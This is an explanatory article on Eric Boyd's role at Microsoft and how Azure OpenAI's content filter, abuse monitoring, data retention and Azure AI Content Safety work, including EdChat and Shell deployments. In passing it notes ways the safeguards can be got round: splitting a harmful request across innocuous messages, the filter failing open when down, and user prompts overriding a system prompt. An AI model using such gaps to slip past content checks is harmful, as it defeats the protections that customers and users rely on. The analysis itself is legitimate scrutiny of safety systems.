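# Eric Boyd on content filtering and Azure AI Content Safety for enterprise customers

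## Eric Boyd's role and how Azure's filters and abuse monitoring work

Eric Boyd is a software executive who ran Microsoft's AI Platform, the group that sells AI models and related tools to businesses through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. He joined the company in 2009 to work on Bing's advertising business, and in 2018 chief executive Satya Nadella put him in charge of the Azure AI team, according to CRN's *Anthropic Taps Microsoft Azure AI Veteran For Infrastructure Role*. His Microsoft biography page, *Eric Boyd posts*, lists Azure OpenAI Service, Azure Machine Learning and "Responsible AI/Content Safety" among his team's products. He left in spring 2026 after nearly 17 years, GeekWire reported, and joined the AI developer Anthropic.

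Azure OpenAI Service, now called Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models, lets businesses build OpenAI's models into their own software. Microsoft runs a content filter alongside those models. The filter uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to check inputs and outputs, and it blocks whatever exceeds a set limit. The classifiers come from Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's service for scoring text and images for harmful content. Microsoft also runs abuse monitoring, a separate check for customers who repeatedly misuse the service. Boyd spoke publicly about these systems only briefly, and colleagues, above all Sarah Bird, gave most of the detailed explanations. Microsoft's documentation, much of it in versions from June 2026, describes how the systems work.

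### One request, step by step

An editor at a publishing company might paste the last chapter of a crime novel into an in-house assistant and ask for a summary. The publisher's application passes the text to Azure OpenAI through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Developers call the text sent to the model the "prompt" and the text it returns the "completion".

The classifiers first grade the prompt in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), assigning each a severity level of safe, low, medium or high. If any category reaches the level at which the filter begins to block, the request fails. A yes-or-no classifier, which Microsoft turns on by default, also checks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its rules. In a chat with many turns, these checks cover the latest user message, according to Microsoft's June 2026 guide to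 configuring the filter. If a user spreads a harmful request over five innocuous messages, the classifiers would therefore seem to grade each message separately, leaving the check on the model's answer to catch the combined request.

When Azure blocks a prompt, the application receives an HTTP 400 (bad request) error labeled `content_filter` instead of an answer, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as of April 2026. The sample error on that page includes the message "The response was filtered", even though the prompt triggered the filter, so a developer has to check another field to learn whether the prompt or the response was the problem.

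If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer, which the classifiers also grade. By default, Microsoft also compares the answer with known text, such as song lyrics, and with source code from public repositories. Unlike a blocked prompt, a blocked answer reaches the application with HTTP 200, the code for success, and usually has no content. Its `finish_reason` field reads `content_filter` instead of the usual `stop` or `length`. A developer who checks only for errors will miss the block and may show the editor a blank box.

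Long answers occasionally come through only in part. This is normal with streaming, where the application displays the answer as the model writes it. If the filter finds something over the threshold, the text stops after the reader has already seen the opening. An application can also request several alternative answers at once. The filter checks each one separately, so it may withhold one and let the others through.

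Microsoft tells developers that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering." The unchecked answer goes out with an error note in the part of the response that normally holds the filter's results, and Microsoft advises developers to look for that note. The service therefore puts availability ahead of filtering, and a customer who needs every answer checked has to write the code that holds back unchecked ones. This is a sensible choice for a plot summary, but much less obviously so for a homework helper that children use.

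Applications can also receive the filter's grades, which Microsoft calls annotations. These list the category, the severity level, and whether the filter blocked the text. Applications can get them even for text that passes, so the publisher can see how close its ordinary traffic comes to the threshold. Each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking both the prompt and the response adds about 100 to 200 milliseconds. The filter doesn't cover Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

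### Categories, severity levels and the default

The four categories are broader than their names suggest. In Microsoft's June 2026 definitions, hate covers ordinary bullying, along with attacks on people and discriminatory language about them for reasons such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. Sexual content ranges from vulgar language to child abuse. Violence includes weapons and stalking as well as physical injury, and self-harm includes eating disorders.

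Microsoft sets the filter's default threshold at medium severity for all four categories, in both prompts and completions. At this setting, the filter blocks passages rated medium or high and allows those rated low or safe.

| Severity level | What it covers | An example from the violence category | Default result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sensitive words in harmless contexts such as news, history or medicine | Technical specifications of a hunting rifle | Passes |
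| Low | Prejudiced views, mild fictional scenes, personal experiences | A violent scene in a novel that does not glorify it | Passes |
| Medium | Graphic depictions, bullying, content that promotes harmful acts | Instructions for hurting a person or an animal | Blocked |
| High | Extremist content, explicit depictions, endorsement of serious harm | Terrorist propaganda or the planning of an attack | Blocked |

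The crime novel should therefore pass, as long as its last chapter is no more violent than most. Historical material is less clear-cut. Microsoft rates historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium severity even "without endorsement or glorification", but it also lists history and education among the contexts that make violent terms safe. If the same publisher produces school textbooks, the default filter could block a harmless chapter. That might not strictly be a false positive, meaning harmless content wrongly flagged, because the classifier would have applied Microsoft's definition as written.

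Self-harm has a similar overlap, with more at stake. Microsoft rates personal experiences related to self-harm, including the search for professional help, as low severity, and wishes and personal experiences about suicide as medium. Someone who tells a support chat that they want to die may trigger an HTTP error, and what they see depends on how the developer handles it.

Customers can raise or lower the filter's threshold, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off. A threshold of "low" blocks content of low severity and above, so Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, in its December 2025 version, describes it as the strictest configuration. Microsoft's newer pages from June 2026, on severity levels and on "guardrails" (its new name for content filters), label "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive. This is almost certainly a mistake, because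 the descriptions beside those labels show the reverse. A customer who trusted the labels and chose "high" to be safe would let medium-severity content through.

Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary in other languages. The definitions describe how the classifiers should treat a passage but include no error rates, even for those eight languages, so customers have to test how often the classifiers follow the definitions on their own text.

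### Abuse monitoring

The filter handles one exchange at a time. With filtering alone, a customer whose users sent a thousand forbidden prompts a day would get a thousand errors but could continue the next day. Abuse monitoring addresses this by looking for recurring content or behavior that may violate the Code of Conduct, the usage rules for Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft described the procedure in its July 2025 documentation and kept the same steps in the April 2026 version.

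Abuse monitoring starts with classifiers that mark harmful text and images in prompts and completions and assign them severity levels. Algorithms then look for patterns in the customer's traffic over time. The score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content, and with signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts. As described, none of this depends on whether the filter blocked the text, so a customer who relaxes the filter's thresholds should not expect to escape monitoring.

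The score applies to the customer's Azure resource, the unit under which it runs its models, rather than to the person who typed the prompt. Microsoft explained this in March 2024, when it contrasted abuse monitoring with another feature that reports abusive individual users to the customer if the customer sends an identifier for each user. A few abusive users can therefore put a whole company's access at risk, so the company needs its own way to find them.

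Microsoft may then sample the flagged prompts and completions for review. By default, an AI model checks whether they were flagged correctly. Microsoft added AI review to its data privacy documentation in November 2024. When the AI review's confidence is too low in a complicated case, or the review is unavailable, authorized Microsoft employees confirm or correct the finding under set guidelines.

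Once the review has confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer typically gets a chance to explain, or to fix the problem and prevent it from happening again. If the customer fails to address the abuse, Microsoft may suspend or terminate their access.

The opportunity to explain may help a small customer less than a large one. Le (2026), a customer with startup credits and no support contract, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Azure had reported suspicious activity after a single run and that no model would deploy for days afterwards. A moderator passed on the product team's finding that the platform's abuse detection had temporarily blocked the resource. By then, Le had refused to pay for a support request. We can't tell from one forum thread how common such blocks are or whether this one was a mistake.

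### What Microsoft keeps and who can read it

Microsoft says it stores no prompts or completions for content filtering. Automated abuse review doesn't store any either. Human review does require storage, because reviewers read the prompts and completions later.

For that purpose Microsoft stores prompts and completions, according to its data privacy documentation, last revised on 3 October 2025. Microsoft keeps each customer's data logically separate and in the same geography as the customer's resource. The reviewers are Microsoft employees who look up individual requests by ID from secured workstations, with a team manager's approval. For models that a customer deploys in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also there. OpenAI has no access to the data, and Microsoft promises not to train generative models on it without the customer's permission.

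It is less clear how much data the store holds, and for how long. Reviewers may open only data that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, but this rule doesn't establish whether unflagged text is also stored. In September 2024, Microsoft's privacy page still stated that Azure OpenAI stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's forum, pointed out that this sentence had been removed and asked whether the policy had changed too. A moderator who works for Microsoft replied that retention of up to 30 days still applied. The October 2025 revision gives no period for this store, and a forum reply is weak evidence for a company that has to tell its own clients how long Microsoft keeps their data.

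Some customers object to Microsoft storing their prompts at all, however well it guards them. Microsoft recognizes that customers with highly sensitive or confidential data may not want it to store their prompts and have people read them, or may not "have the right to permit" it. The lack of rights is harder to get around, because a law firm's prompts contain its clients' secrets and a hospital's contain patient records, and neither institution can simply waive those people's confidentiality. Their everyday documents also describe assaults, injuries and suicide attempts, the kind of text the classifiers are designed to detect.

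Microsoft offers modified abuse monitoring, under which it neither stores prompts and completions for abuse review nor lets people review them. Customers have to apply through Limited Access, Microsoft's approval procedure for certain AI services and settings. In June 2026 Microsoft accepted applications only from customers managed by its account teams or enrolled in an eligible program, and it warned of stricter criteria for some advanced models. Approved customers can check that the change has taken effect in the Azure portal, where the resource's properties show `ContentLogging` with the value "false". The entry doesn't appear while storage is on.

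Even after approval, Microsoft may still run automated review on prompts and completions as they pass through. If that review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of a later suspension.

Microsoft also concedes that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, though it doesn't say by how much or in which direction. Reviewers confirm or correct what the machine found, so without them the system could miss real abuse or leave a law firm under suspicion because of its case files. Microsoft tells these customers to be ready to respond to a notice if they want to avoid a service interruption. Because Microsoft's abuse-monitoring store would hold none of their prompts, they would probably have to defend themselves using their own logs.

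## January to March 2023: approved access, default filters and four layers of protection

Eric Boyd presented these systems to customers in three launch posts on Microsoft's Azure blog in early 2023. In each post he announced a product and discussed safety briefly near the end. He gave customers a little more to do with each successive post.

### 16 January: access by use case

On 16 January Boyd announced that Azure OpenAI Service was generally available. This meant that more businesses could apply for access, though in cloud computing the phrase usually means that anyone with an account can sign up. Boyd wrote that Microsoft required developers to describe their intended use before it let them in, and that content filters checked both the input and the generated text for abusive, hateful and offensive material. If Microsoft confirmed that a developer had broken its rules, it might ask the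 developer to take "immediate action to prevent further abuse". SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Azure OpenAI Service generally available* (2023) also attributed this wording to him.

This is a gentle account of enforcement. Boyd mentioned neither suspension nor human review of flagged prompts.

The application procedure, Limited Access, required more than Boyd's one sentence suggests. According to the July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers picked their use cases from a list on the registration form, attested to each one, and filed another form to add more. Microsoft could refuse them at its "sole discretion". A Microsoft training unit from June 2024, *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies*, outlines two rounds of registration, one to experiment and another to go into production. The publisher with the crime novel would have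 registered its assistant for summaries, and might have had to apply again if it later wanted the assistant to answer readers' letters.

Approval in advance can stop uses that a filter can't. For example, Microsoft's rules at the time banned chatbots built for companionship, which could do harm through messages that a classifier rates as safe. But Microsoft was judging only what customers wrote on a form, and it would have had to rely on later monitoring to notice a customer who did something different from what they had described.

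Microsoft has since dropped registration for most customers, so most businesses now make the first judgment about whether their applications are acceptable. By June 2026 it allowed any use that complied with its contract terms and Code of Conduct, but kept Limited Access for certain models and for exemptions from filtering and monitoring. The old rule lasted longer in the government cloud, where Microsoft's September 2025 form, *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, still restricted customers to the uses they had listed.

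### 9 March: four levels of protection

Boyd gave his fullest list when he announced ChatGPT on Azure. By then the service had more than 1,000 customers. Writing on Microsoft's blog, he warned that generative models create new problems, such as convincing but incorrect text, and he described protections at four levels:

1. Application-level protections that "put the customer in charge", such as explaining that AI generated the text and making the user approve it.
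2. Technical protections, such as filters on inputs and outputs.
3. Process and policy, from systems for reporting abuse to service level agreements.
4. Documentation, such as design guidelines and "transparency notes" on a model's benefits and what Microsoft has tested.

It is unclear whether Boyd wanted to put the publisher or the editor in charge. The publisher is Azure's customer, but the editor reads the label and approves the summary, and Boyd's example fits the editor better. In its own products, such as GitHub Copilot, Microsoft can add the label and the approval step itself. On Azure, it receives only the API call and has no control over the editor's screen, so the publisher has to build the label and the approval step. Boyd wrote that Microsoft "employs" all four levels, but the first depends on software that its Azure customers write.

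User approval also catches factual errors, which the classifiers don't check for. They would pass a polite summary that names the wrong murderer, but an editor who has read the book would notice.

The third level oddly combines a channel for reporting abuse, which helps Microsoft find misuse, with a service level agreement, which is normally a promise about uptime.

### 21 March: GPT-4 and the Code of Conduct

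Twelve days later, Boyd announced GPT-4 on Azure. Existing customers had to apply again for the new model and state their use case, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Previews GPT 4 AI Model on Azure OpenAI Service* (2023).

Boyd referred readers to his previous post for the "layered approach", then described it somewhat differently. He wrote that Microsoft's "integrated safety system" protects against undesirable inputs and outputs and monitors for misuse. He added that Microsoft gives customers guidance on building applications and expects them "to comply with the Azure OpenAI Code of Conduct."

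He credited the next layer to OpenAI's research, which had used human feedback to make GPT-4 itself less likely to produce a harmful response. When the model refuses a request, the application receives ordinary text instead of a filter error, so a developer who counts only those errors will miss the refusal.

Boyd rarely said who was responsible for a layer, so the customer's column below is based partly on the Code of Conduct and partly on inference from what only the customer can do.

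| Layer | Microsoft's part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Application design | Offers guidance and best practices | Labels AI text and has a user approve it |
| Technical filtering | Runs the filter on prompts and completions | Adds its own limits on inputs and outputs |
| Process and policy | Approves access and monitors for misuse | Declares its uses, follows the Code, stops abuse when asked |
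| Documentation | Publishes design guidelines and transparency notes | Reads and applies them |
| Model training, from GPT-4 on | Supplies the model that OpenAI trained | None that Boyd named |

Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* made Boyd's expectation much more concrete. Its July 2024 version required customers to test their applications thoroughly, set up feedback channels, look for fraudulent users, and implement human oversight and "strong technical limits on inputs and outputs", though all of these requirements applied only "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". It also barred customers from going beyond the use cases they had declared.

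Text that passes the filter can still breach the Code. Microsoft applies its content rules "regardless of content filter settings", and some are stricter than the default filter. Read literally, the ban on self-injury content covers even descriptions, while the default filter allows a low-severity account of someone's own experience. A support line for people in distress could therefore breach the Code many times a day with text that the filter allows. Microsoft seems unlikely to enforce the rule that way, but the customer has to trust that it won't.

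In 2025 Microsoft replaced this Code with one for all its enterprise AI services. Customers must now disclose that AI generated an output, a practice Boyd had given as an example on 9 March. Microsoft removed companionship from the list of banned chatbot purposes but kept the ban on erotic and romantic chatbots. At its sole discretion, Microsoft may end access for customers it deems to have violated the Code, which is much harsher than the request for "immediate action" in Boyd's January post.

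### Who pays for a wrong block

Boyd gave no figures for how often any layer fails, and he didn't mention that extra layers can block more harmless content. Suppose, for illustration, that the model and the filter each let through 10% of harmful requests and each block 1% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both, but almost 2% of harmless requests are blocked. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because odd wording can cause errors in both. More harmful requests would then get through, but fewer harmless ones would be blocked.

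Boyd also did not say who bears the cost of those refusals. Under the May 2024 version of Microsoft's *Plan to manage costs for Azure OpenAI Service*, customers paid for any request that the service had processed, even if it failed, such as when the content filter returned a 400 error. In his GPT-4 post, Boyd gave a price of 3 cents per 1,000 prompt tokens, the chunks of about four characters in which models read text. At that price, a wrongly blocked chapter of 6,000 tokens would have cost the publisher 18 cents.

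Microsoft still used that example in April 2026, but by May it had been replaced with a vaguer rule that charges depend on whether "billable processing occurred." Customers can't tell from the status code alone whether they were charged, so they have to check their bills.

The extra work would matter more to the publisher than the 18 cents, because someone has to notice the block, work out which passage caused it, and get the summary written another way. Boyd didn't mention any way to appeal a wrong block or get compensation for one.

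A small company couldn't easily change the filter either. In July 2024 Microsoft still reserved modified content filters for customers managed by its account teams. When naka (2023) asked for advice about Limited Access on Microsoft's forum, a Microsoft moderator quoted the company's FAQ answer that it was "not able to accept requests to become a managed customer at this time."

Boyd also did not say who is responsible for harmful or unlawful text that gets past every layer. Microsoft later took on part of that risk for copyright claims through its Customer Copyright Commitment. According to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, customers keep their coverage only if they apply the protections Microsoft requires, and they generally have six months to add new ones.

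### What Boyd said about obligation and regulation

In early 2023, Boyd talked about responsibility in broader terms, without discussing content filters, on *Me, Myself, and AI*, a podcast from MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG. When the hosts asked what worried him about AI, he named irresponsible use and the possibility that the benefits wouldn't reach everyone. He said Microsoft was creating the technology, and "if we do it in an uninformed way, then we're responsible for that."

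That is a stronger acceptance of responsibility than anything in the launch posts. Boyd mentioned customers mainly as people who were "always asking for help" with responsible AI, and he gave them no duties. His one detailed example was Microsoft's work with Britain's National Health Service on how to tell whether a model treats different groups fairly.

But he argued that governments had to decide some questions about what societies should allow, because "corporations will make different decisions." His example was face recognition for law enforcement, which he said Microsoft didn't offer but couldn't stop others from offering. Microsoft applies a narrower rule to its customers. The Code bans face recognition by or for state and local police in the United States, and it bans real-time face recognition "in the wild" on mobile cameras for police anywhere.

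Boyd's argument seems to apply to content filters too, since a customer who finds Microsoft's too strict can look for a provider with looser ones. He didn't apply it to filters on the podcast.

On 20 March, the day before the GPT-4 post, Boyd spoke at an investor event with Jessica Hawk, who led product marketing for data and AI (Microsoft, *IR Fireside Chat Series*, 2023). When the host raised responsible AI, Boyd left the answer to Hawk. She pointed to the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI, which the company had published in June 2022 as a "playbook" for customers.

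### Microsoft's shared responsibility model

"Shared responsibility" is a fair description of the arrangement in Boyd's posts, and Microsoft uses the phrase for AI, though Boyd didn't use it in the three posts or on the podcast. The idea comes from cloud computing, where the provider typically secures its data centers and the customer secures what it puts in them. Outside Microsoft, Manral (2023) proposed a version for generative AI in *Generative AI*, published that July on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

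Microsoft's guide to the AI version divides the work into three layers. The platform is the model and the infrastructure that runs it, the application is the software around the model, and usage is what people do with that software. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it. For Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft runs the platform and its built-in safety system. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* makes customers accountable for "application safety systems" and for the plugins that connect a model to other software. Customers must also train their users and validate what the model produces.

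Microsoft's shared responsibility model divides tasks by who performs them. Microsoft's filter protects the platform, and the application needs its own safety system to inspect its instructions to the AI model and its exchanges with plugins and data sources. Boyd sorted protections by kind instead, so a reader of his posts could conclude that Microsoft takes care of filtering. Microsoft suggests Azure AI Content Safety for the application's safety system, so customers can pay Microsoft for a tool to carry out their share of the duties. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, similarly advises companies that build on someone else's model to add content filtering, usage monitoring and audit logs.

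Microsoft still recommends four layers of protection, but they differ from the four Boyd described. *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* lists the current layers as the model, the safety system, the application and "positioning", which means telling people what the system can and can't do. The safety training that Boyd added for GPT-4 now belongs to the first layer, and process and policy is no longer a separate layer. Developers now share responsibility for documentation. Boyd described notes that Microsoft wrote for developers, whereas Microsoft now advises developers to write guides for their own users.

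Microsoft advises organizations to start with ready-made products such as Copilot, where it runs the whole application, because these require less responsibility and expertise from the customer. Azure OpenAI Service, which Boyd promoted in his launch posts, requires more of both, and Microsoft recommends it only for needs that the ready-made products don't meet.

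## May to December 2023: a separate safety service and settings for customers

In his launch posts, Boyd presented content filtering as part of Azure OpenAI Service. In May 2023 Microsoft began offering the classifiers separately as Azure AI Content Safety, so businesses could also use them on text and images unrelated to OpenAI's models. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's responsible AI lead, introduced the product at the company's Build conference, according to Shteriova (2023) in *Microsoft Introduces Azure AI Content Safety*. Boyd commented on it at its general release in October and again in a December interview.

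### The May preview and its critics

The separate service only scores content, whereas in Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's own filter blocks it. If someone posts a threat on a gaming forum, the forum's software sends the post to Microsoft, receives a severity score for each of the four harm categories, and compares the scores with limits the forum's owner has chosen. The software can then delete the post, hold it for a moderator or publish it.

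Zarfati (2023), in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, demonstrated the service for Microsoft with a sentence that begins in English, ends in French, and tells someone to twist a man's arm and punch him in the face until he loses consciousness. The service scored it 4 (medium) for violence on a scale from 0 to 6, and 0 in the other categories. Customers didn't have to specify the language, which is useful on forums where people switch languages mid-sentence. Microsoft charged 75 cents per 1,000 text records and $1.50 per 1,000 images.

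Some coverage was hostile. Bounding Into Comics' *Microsoft Begins Public Offering Of 'Azure AI Content Safety'* (2023) called AI the latest invention that "the powers that be" would abuse to "suppress communication". The article gave no example of the tool being used this way, and each platform decides what to remove. But Microsoft's definitions determine which posts score high on every platform that uses the service, and people whose posts are removed may never learn that Microsoft was involved.

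A Microsoft spokesperson had told the news site TechCrunch that the new models gave "clear and understandable explanations" of why content was flagged or removed. The sample output in Zarfati's post contains only a category and a number. A moderator could tell a user that their deleted comment scored 4 for violence, but not which words led to that score.

Another worry was that the classifiers would misread gamers who talk about "attacking" something. According to TheBlaze's *Microsoft launches AI to moderate 'harmful content' and 'inappropriate' speech and images*, a Microsoft spokesperson replied that linguistic and fairness experts had written guidelines that took context into account, and that the company had trained the models to follow them. The spokesperson added that "AI will always make some mistakes" and recommended human checks for uses that required almost no errors.

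Shteriova raised the problem of bias. Researchers at Penn State had found that toxicity classifiers often treat text about people with disabilities as negative, and another study had found racial bias in Perspective, Google's rival tool. Neither finding was about Microsoft's classifiers, so they are a reason to test Microsoft's tool rather than evidence against it. Microsoft's answer about experts and guidelines describes how it built the tool but not how well it works. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) notice promised fewer false positives because the service could handle "nuance and context", but gave no numbers.

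### The October release, EdChat and Shell

Microsoft made the service generally available on 17 October. Boyd's main reason for the release was commercial. In Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, he said that a standalone product let the company serve customers with "a much wider array of business needs". These customers included businesses that used open-source or other companies' models, and businesses that had to moderate what their users wrote. He also pointed to Microsoft's decades of moderating content, from Xbox forums to Bing, and called trust "a cornerstone of the Microsoft brand".

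Bird explained why customers would want different settings. She said a gaming platform would likely set different standards for violent language than a classroom would.

Microsoft's classroom example was EdChat, a chatbot that South Australia's Department for Education had built with the company. Nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers at eight secondary schools tried it in a pilot that was ending as Microsoft released Content Safety. Simon Chapman, the department's director of digital architecture, called the service "a must-have" and said the department couldn't have moved so fast without it. He said it blocked inappropriate questions and filtered harmful answers, so teachers could concentrate on education instead of overseeing content. This is in some tension with Microsoft's advice in May that people should check the results wherever errors matter most.

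The other customer was the energy company Shell, whose employees use a platform called Shell E to build applications on open-source and other language models. Siva Chamarti, a senior technical manager there, said that Content Safety checked every input and output before anything reached users. Shell's teams used the platform for drafting, translation and code, and were exploring molecular generation. Content Safety would help little there, because classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm aren't designed to recognize dangerous molecules.

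Both accounts come from the company that sells the product, and neither includes a measured error rate. Han (2023) repeated them for developers in *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Content Safety* and described a finer severity scale from 0 to 7, also without error rates.

Microsoft's follow-up story, *EdChat* (2024), described the students' freedom to type what they liked as a practical evaluation of the filter, and the department's chief information officer, Daniel Hughes, said "we now know that EdChat was safe". But only about 20 percent of the students, roughly 300 people, actively used EdChat during the eight-week trial. Someone would also have had to read conversations that the filter let through to find out what it had missed, and Microsoft reported no such check.

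In *What do schools and teachers think of AI in classrooms?*, Kovanovic, de Laat and Marrone drew on a survey of about 90 teachers and 700 students in the trials. Teachers felt safer with EdChat than with ChatGPT, but said the filters sometimes interfered with lessons on history, reproductive health and politics. One history teacher found the "censorship" hard to get around.

In the appendix to an external review, South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat* (2024), history, health and physical education, and civics together made up about 18 percent of student conversations. That figure overstates the share of sensitive conversations because the health category includes sport and fitness. The reviewers also called their figures indicative only. They analyzed who used EdChat and what for, and none of the charts listed in the appendix covers the filter's mistakes.

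The department also had to build safeguards that Microsoft's scores don't provide. If a student's message triggers the filter, the school may receive an alert through its existing internet filtering system, according to the South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat* page. The alert goes to the principal by default. Outside school hours, it may not arrive until the next school day, even if the message was about suicide.

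The department also wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, that limits EdChat to educational answers. The education minister's written answer in the Parliament of South Australia's *EdChat Project* (2025) claimed that this "prevents" students and staff from tricking EdChat into inappropriate responses. That claim is too strong because users' prompts can override a model's instructions, which is why Microsoft sells jailbreak detection.

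### Boyd's "tools and dials"

In December 2023 VentureBeat asked Boyd whether Microsoft offered a single governance framework for its AI products or left governance to its customers. He replied that companies have their own standards, which Microsoft has to work with. He also said Microsoft makes the same promises for every product, including that all of them would be "protected by Azure Content Safety". He said customers would have "tools and dials" to adjust those safety systems as they liked.

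This is Boyd's clearest statement about adjustable filtering. He says Microsoft supplies the protection and the customer decides how strict it should be, which divides the roles more sharply than his launch posts did.

Microsoft does apply Content Safety by default to many other companies' models in its catalog, but it warns that filtering isn't available for certain types of model there. The Azure OpenAI filter doesn't cover Whisper either. Customers can change the filter settings only within limits that Boyd didn't mention.

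Asked how Microsoft was tackling hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, Boyd described training methods that steer a model's responses and prompts that supply the model with specific data. He didn't offer Content Safety as an answer to this problem either. He said the model is a copilot and the person remains the author. When another person misspeaks in conversation, he said, "you correct it and you move on", and people could treat a model the same way.

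That works for a programmer who can see that the code is wrong, but much less well for a student who asks EdChat about cell division because they don't understand it yet. One teacher in the survey by Kovanovic and colleagues worried that students would take the answers "at face value".

The interviewer asked whether Microsoft would soon remove the cautions in its transparency note for Azure OpenAI, which advised against using the service in high-stakes situations or where accurate, up-to-date information was crucial. Boyd didn't say whether it would, but he said customers would become more comfortable as they learned what to expect from the tool. He then discussed Microsoft's internal standard and impact assessments. Familiarity may help people use a model more sensibly, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

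Elsewhere in the interview he was more cautious. He said companies did best when they used models to create content, summarize, write code or search their data, and that Microsoft sometimes had to "walk them back" from grander ideas. Yet he also cited Nuance, a Microsoft company whose products used the models to help write medical records from conversations between doctors and patients. Mistakes in medical records can have serious consequences, but Microsoft seems to have considered such uses acceptable with enough care. Its 2025 Code of Conduct similarly allows AI in decisions that could seriously affect someone's legal position, finances or job prospects, provided there is "appropriate human oversight".

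### A violent passage under three settings

Zarfati's sentence about beating a man unconscious shows how the filter settings work in Azure OpenAI Service. Suppose a game studio wants the model to write it as an order from a gang boss, and a school wants to keep such content away from 13-year-olds. The school sets the violence threshold to low, so the filter blocks anything rated low or above. The studio sets it to high, so the filter blocks only content rated high. The default is medium.

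| Passage | Likely violence rating | School (low) | Default (medium) | Game (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fight in a novel that doesn't glorify it | Low | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| The order to beat a man unconscious | Medium | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| A neutral account of the Holocaust | Medium | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| A plan to bomb a hospital | High | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

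The school's strict setting could block ordinary schoolwork. Microsoft wrote that EdChat's testers had used it to research the plot of *Of Mice and Men*, a novel in which one of the two main characters shoots the other. An accurate summary could easily get a low severity rating for violence, and the strict setting would then block it. Microsoft didn't disclose which thresholds EdChat used.

History is a harder problem because no filter setting solves it. Under Microsoft's definitions, a neutral account of the Holocaust gets the same rating as instructions for hurting someone. A history teacher who needs such accounts has to let those instructions through the filter too, and rely on the model or the system prompt to stop them. Customers can use blocklists to block additional words and patterns, but not to exempt text from the filter.

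Customers can at least use different settings in different places. Each category has its own threshold, which can differ for prompts and answers. Microsoft explains that an application can also name a custom filter in each request, which overrides the usual one for that request. A school system could therefore use one filter for Year 8 and another for Year 12 history. Hughes had something like this in mind when he spoke of readjusting EdChat's settings "for different cohorts".

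The same guide advises customers to "start restrictive" by choosing "higher severity thresholds", but a higher threshold blocks less content. Microsoft's labels have the same reversal. A school that followed the advice literally would start with the game studio's more permissive setting.

### Who can loosen the filter or switch it off

When Microsoft released Content Safety in October 2023, Azure OpenAI Service customers could make the built-in filter stricter than the default but not looser, so the studio could not have chosen its setting there. If EdChat used that filter during its first pilot, the department couldn't simply have relaxed it for history lessons.

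Microsoft changed this on 15 November, three weeks before Boyd's interview was published. Zarfati (2023) wrote in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* that all customers could now choose to block only high-severity content if their use required it. Customers still had to apply for Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off.

He also announced an asynchronous filter, which checks the model's answer while showing it to users. Answers appear faster, but users may see harmful text before the check is complete. Microsoft at first reserved this option for approved customers, then opened it to all customers in 2024, according to its *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*.

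By early 2025 customers could also turn off jailbreak detection and the checks for copied text and code. They did not need approval to do this, but they might lose copyright coverage. Microsoft explained that customers did need approval to change the filters for the four harm categories, even to use "annotate only", a setting in which the classifiers report what they find but block nothing. Only managed customers, those with a Microsoft account team, could apply, and Microsoft said on the same page that it was "not possible to become a managed customer" at the time.

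The rule is much the same in 2026, though Microsoft now also accepts applications from customers in an eligible program. Other customers can loosen the controls for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm but can't delete them.

Small companies have run into this rule repeatedly. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) complained on Microsoft's forum that the filters were too strict and that Microsoft had refused a request to remove them. Bell's startup, described in *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), handles sensitive material and had already set its filters to block only high-severity content. The filter blocked a prompt in which Bell could find no such content, and blocked it again after the company removed anything that someone might misread. Microsoft rejected Bell's application to modify the filters, giving the reason as "Unmanaged".

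Only Bell's side is public, so the block may have been correct. But Microsoft based its refusal on Bell's account status, not on what the startup does or whether it needs the exemption. Microsoft also told Bell that it wasn't accepting applications for managed status, much as it had told naka in 2023. Buying Content Safety separately wouldn't have helped, since the built-in filter would still have checked every prompt. Customers can report a wrong block through a feedback button or to Azure Support, but they can't override it.

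Microsoft now lets customers build agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks, and assign each agent its own filter. Microsoft warns that this filter completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the studio sets a strict limit on its model and one of its developers then gives an agent a looser one, the looser limit applies.

The Code of Conduct still applies to customers who use a permitted setting. Its ban on content that "describes, features, or promotes graphic violence or gore" could cover much of what the game studio's high threshold lets through. Bird's gaming example suggests that Microsoft doesn't mean to forbid violent games, but the studio would be wise to get that in writing.

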